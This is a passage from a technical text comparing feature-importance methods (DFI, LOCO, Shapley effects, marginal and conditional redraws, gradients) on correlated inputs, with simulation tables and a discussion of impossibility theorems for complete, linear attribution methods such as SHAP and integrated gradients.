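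One simulation by Du and colleagues has ten normally distributed inputs, 2,000 examples and the label 5·x_1 plus noise. Only x_1 and x_2 are correlated. They estimated μ with random forests and averaged the results over 100 runs. With a correlation of 0.2, every method identified x_1. With a correlation of 0.8, the LOCO score of x_1 shrank, as expected, because its ideal value falls from 24 to 9. The score of x_1 stayed at 16 or more with DFI, Shapley values and a decorrelated version of LOCO.

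DFI and Shapley values gave x_2 some of the importance, but the decorrelated version did not. DFI's ideal scores are 17 for x_1 and 8 for x_2, so almost a third of the importance goes to an input that the formula leaves out. The decorrelated version, by Verdinelli and Wasserman, targets the marginal redraw index of μ, which is 25 for x_1 and 0 for x_2.

An input can get this kind of credit even when it is uncorrelated with the input that the label depends on. In another simulation, the label was again 5·x_1 plus noise, but x_2 was 3·x_1² plus noise, which makes the two inputs dependent but uncorrelated. DFI and Shapley values still gave x_2 some importance.

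Du and colleagues say that DFI describes the population, not a particular fitted model, and that a high score doesn't make an input indispensable. The score also depends on how we choose the independent coordinates. For f = x_1 and an exact copy x_2, they choose coordinates that give each input the whole variance, whereas their formula for correlated normal inputs approaches one half for each as the correlation approaches 1. Screening with DFI is also harder because the usual confidence intervals fail when the true importance is zero. Du and colleagues widen the intervals to address this.

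*Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (Fröhlich, Durst and Behr, 2025) changes the training instead of the score. At each step, the method picks an input with probability proportional to its current mean absolute gradient. It then draws the next batch of examples with weights that make this input roughly independent of the others.

The test used networks with 1,000 inputs and 50,000 examples. Seven inputs determined the label, and some decoys had correlations above 0.7 with one of these seven. The ranking score below is 1 when every relevant input has a larger mean absolute gradient than every decoy. The margin is the lowest score of a relevant input minus the highest score of a decoy, on a scale from 0 to 1.

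| Label | Ranking, ordinary training | Ranking, weighted | Margin, ordinary training | Margin, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the inputs | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.193 | 0.213 |
| Sum of thresholds | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.293 | 0.313 |
| Products of thresholds | 0.970 | 0.983 | 0.009 | 0.064 |

The weighting helped a little and lowered R² by about 0.01 on the two sums. But weighted training produces a different network, so its scores can't show what an existing one ignores. The results for ordinary training are more relevant here. With plenty of data, plain averaged gradients ranked the inputs almost perfectly despite the correlated decoys, much better than in the small-sample benchmarks. However, this ranking doesn't show that the decoys' scores were close to zero.

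### What the impossibility theorems prove

SHAP and integrated gradients explain one prediction at a time, and people often take a score of zero to mean that the input made no difference. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this inference is unsafe for every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over some baseline, such as the training data or a black image. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of one-input functions, it scores each input using only that input's function.

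Bilodeau and colleagues consider how a model's output behaves as x_j moves within a distance δ of its current value. For any such behaviour and any score, they construct a model that has both. A rule based only on the score therefore can't tell two behaviours apart, and in the worst case it does no better than random guessing. The proof requires a baseline that reaches outside this range and a class of models that includes certain simple piecewise linear functions. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second condition.

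A function f of one input shows why. If the baseline is 0 and the current value is 1, completeness requires the score to be f(1) − f(0).

| Function | Score | Slope at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| \|2x − 1\| | 0 | 2 |
| min(1, 2x) | 1 | 0 |

The first function is steep at the current value but gets a score of 0. The second is flat there but gets a score of 1.

For small enough changes, the plain gradient separates models that respond from models that barely respond without error, while complete and linear methods still fail. This success is modest because the gradient describes only changes small enough for the function to be nearly straight. The theorem doesn't apply to ν_j, which isn't complete, but ν_j also describes only such small changes around each point where we take the derivative.

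Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They changed one input by up to 10% of its range in either direction and checked whether the scores predicted how the output responded. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but no better than guessing on images.

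The theorem makes it unsafe to conclude from a zero score that a network ignores an input. It doesn't imply that these methods give nonzero scores to inputs the network never uses. Integrated gradients, for example, always gives such an input a score of 0, because the output's derivative with respect to that input is 0 everywhere.

### All the tests on one pair of inputs

The table again uses f = x_1 with standard normal inputs. It gives the scores when x_1 and x_2 have a correlation of 0.9 and when x_2 is an exact copy of x_1. LOCO needs a label, so it appears twice, and DFI uses x_1 as the label. The amounts of computation are for d inputs and N rows.

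| Test | x_1 (0.9) | x_2 (0.9) | x_1 (copy) | x_2 (copy) | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-layer weights | not zero | zero | not zero | zero | none |
| ν_j | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | N backward passes |
| Marginal redraw | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | d·N extra forward passes |
| Conditional redraw | 0.19 | 0 | 0 | 0 | the same, plus d regressions |
| LOCO, label x_1 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 | 0 | d training runs |
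| LOCO, label x_2 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 | d training runs |
| Shapley effect | 0.595 | 0.405 | 0.5 | 0.5 | up to 2^d sets of inputs |
| DFI | 0.595 | 0.405 | 0.5 or 1 | 0.5 or 1 | fitting the independent coordinates |

Only ν_j and the marginal redraw assign a score of 1 to the input the network uses and 0 to the other in both cases. Conditional redrawing marks both inputs as ignored when one is a copy of the other. The two LOCO rows give opposite results at a correlation of 0.9, although the function hasn't changed, because their scores depend on the labels.

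A real network trained on both columns would probably keep a small weight on x_2, so both ν_2 and the marginal redraw would correctly be above zero. A lender legally barred from using x_2 could then set that column's weights to zero and check how much the credit scores change.
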